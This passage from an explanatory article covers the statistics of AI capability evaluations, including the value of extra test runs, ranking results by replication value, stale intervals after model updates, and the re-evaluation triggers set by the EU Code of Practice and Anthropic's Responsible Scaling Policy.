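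A real evaluation only estimates the success rate, so its expected saving is smaller than that from knowing the rate exactly. If m new attempts produce y successes, the expected rate becomes (3.5 + y)/(11 + m), and the company skips the safeguard if this is below 25%. With 40 new attempts, it will skip the safeguard after nine or fewer successes, which has a 33% chance. The expected value of sample information is the average saving over all possible success counts, weighted by their beta-binomial probabilities.

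| New attempts | Average saving | Cost of the attempts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $43,000 | $5,000 | $38,000 |
| 20 | $63,000 | $10,000 | $53,000 |
| 40 | $78,000 | $20,000 | $58,000 |
| 100 | $90,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 200 | $94,000 | $100,000 | −$6,000 |

The best number of new attempts is close to 40, but 30 or 50 would do almost as well. That is far fewer than the 162 needed for a prediction interval of ±10 points, because the company only needs to know whether the rate is above or below 25%. Pooling the old and new attempts is valid here as long as they test the same version.

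Now suppose the safeguard costs $200,000, so that it is worth buying at any rate above 5%. The original result is the same, and so is its prediction interval of 0 to 7 successes in the next ten attempts. But the chance that the true rate is below 5% is only 0.4%, and perfect information about the rate is worth about $170, less than the cost of one attempt. The company should buy the safeguard without further testing. Skipping the safeguard would cost over $1 million on average, far more than the cost of 40 attempts, so the third premise of the original argument is true here, but its conclusion is still wrong.

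The estimate of losses is usually the weakest part of such a calculation. A company may have little idea whether a successful attack would cost $4 million or $400 million, and the size of the loss affects the decision more than another 40 trials would. The calculation also leaves out the delay caused by further testing. If each attempt took 43 hours, about the median for a success by GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardened range, 40 attempts in sequence would take about 72 days. Even so, writing down the threshold and the losses shows which disagreements further testing could settle.

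### Choosing which result to check

An evaluator with money for one fresh evaluation may have dozens of published results to choose from. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, propose ranking candidates by replication value:

replication value = value × uncertainty

They define the expected utility of a claim as value × (1 − uncertainty), where value is the importance of knowing whether the claim is true and uncertainty runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (no idea). Removing all the uncertainty would raise the expected utility to the full value, so the gain is value × uncertainty. They describe this gain as essentially the same as the expected value of perfect information.

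In one illustration, they convert the probability P that a claim will replicate into an uncertainty of 1 − 2|0.5 − P|. The same conversion works for the claim that a success rate is above a threshold. In the safeguard example, the uncertainty is 0.68 with a threshold of 25%, where new trials are worth running, and 0.007 with a threshold of 5%, where they aren't.

This calculation is cruder than the full one because it treats a claim as either true or false. It counts a rate just below the threshold the same as one far below it, although being wrong is worse in the second case. The 2021 paper also recommends using the values only to rank claims, since no replication removes all uncertainty. When some replications are much cheaper than others, it recommends dividing the expected gain by the cost.

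The 2025 paper uses citations per year for value and sample size for uncertainty so that the ranking is easy to compute. *Commentary on Isager et al. (2021) Reflections on the Replication Value (RV)* (2024) objects that replication values barely differ between studies with large samples, such as those over 500. Many benchmarks have more than 500 questions. Sample size is also a poor guide to uncertainty about a model, because a result from 10,000 trials of an obsolete version may be weak evidence about the current one.

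### A narrow interval on an outdated version

Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model whose true average on a benchmark is above 70%. Fifty runs of an old version averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is 65.6% to 66.4%, which is entirely below the threshold, so the developer doesn't need to add safeguards to that version.

The developer then updates the model, and past updates suggest τ is 3 points. The old average is still the best guess for the new version's average, but its standard error for that purpose is now 3.0 points, almost all of it from the update. The chance that the new version's average is above 70% is about 9%. A single run of the new version would have a standard error of only 1.5 points, so it would give a more accurate estimate than the fifty old runs. In general, one new run is more accurate than any number of old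 runs when τ is larger than s.

An evaluator who looked only at the width of the standard interval would therefore spend money rerunning the wrong evaluations. They might rerun a small evaluation of a current model because its interval is wide, but would not rerun a large evaluation of a model that has since been replaced.

### What triggers re-evaluation in practice

Rules for developers of advanced models mostly use the calendar and changes to the model to trigger evaluations. Companies that choose to sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define themselves. The chapter covers models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. These points can depend on, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when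 the model runs, or the model's tools or access.

A full risk assessment is due before release and whenever a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training or new tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
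- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- developments that undermine the validity of earlier evaluations or greatly improve evaluation methods.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also says the process applies before a significant update. Signatories must also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt for a model if its capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to an accepted reference model.

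None of the listed examples is a wide statistical interval, but the last item also covers "other reasons" for thinking the assessment materially inaccurate, which could be read to include a result based on very few trials.

When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, signatories to the Code must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. The Code does not prescribe a calculation, but a developer could reasonably compare the threshold with the upper end of a confidence interval. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, the upper end of Wilson's interval is 60%, and after 30 in 100 it is 40%. If the threshold were 50%, a developer using this approach would have to treat the first result as a possible breach, and would have a reason to run more attempts.

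Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also relied on time intervals. In an October 2024 entry on the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) said it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover all publicly deployed models, and internal models that could pose significant additional risks. The latest listed version, 3.3, took effect in May 2026 and refined how the company handles updates about an individual model's risks between scheduled reports.

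Triggers based on capability changes work only if someone detects the change. Suppose a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts at a task, and the developer later checks it with a light test of 20 attempts. By the normal approximation, the prediction interval for the success rate in the light test runs from 8% to 52%. If the model's true success rate has risen to 45%, the observed rate will exceed the upper limit only about one time in four.
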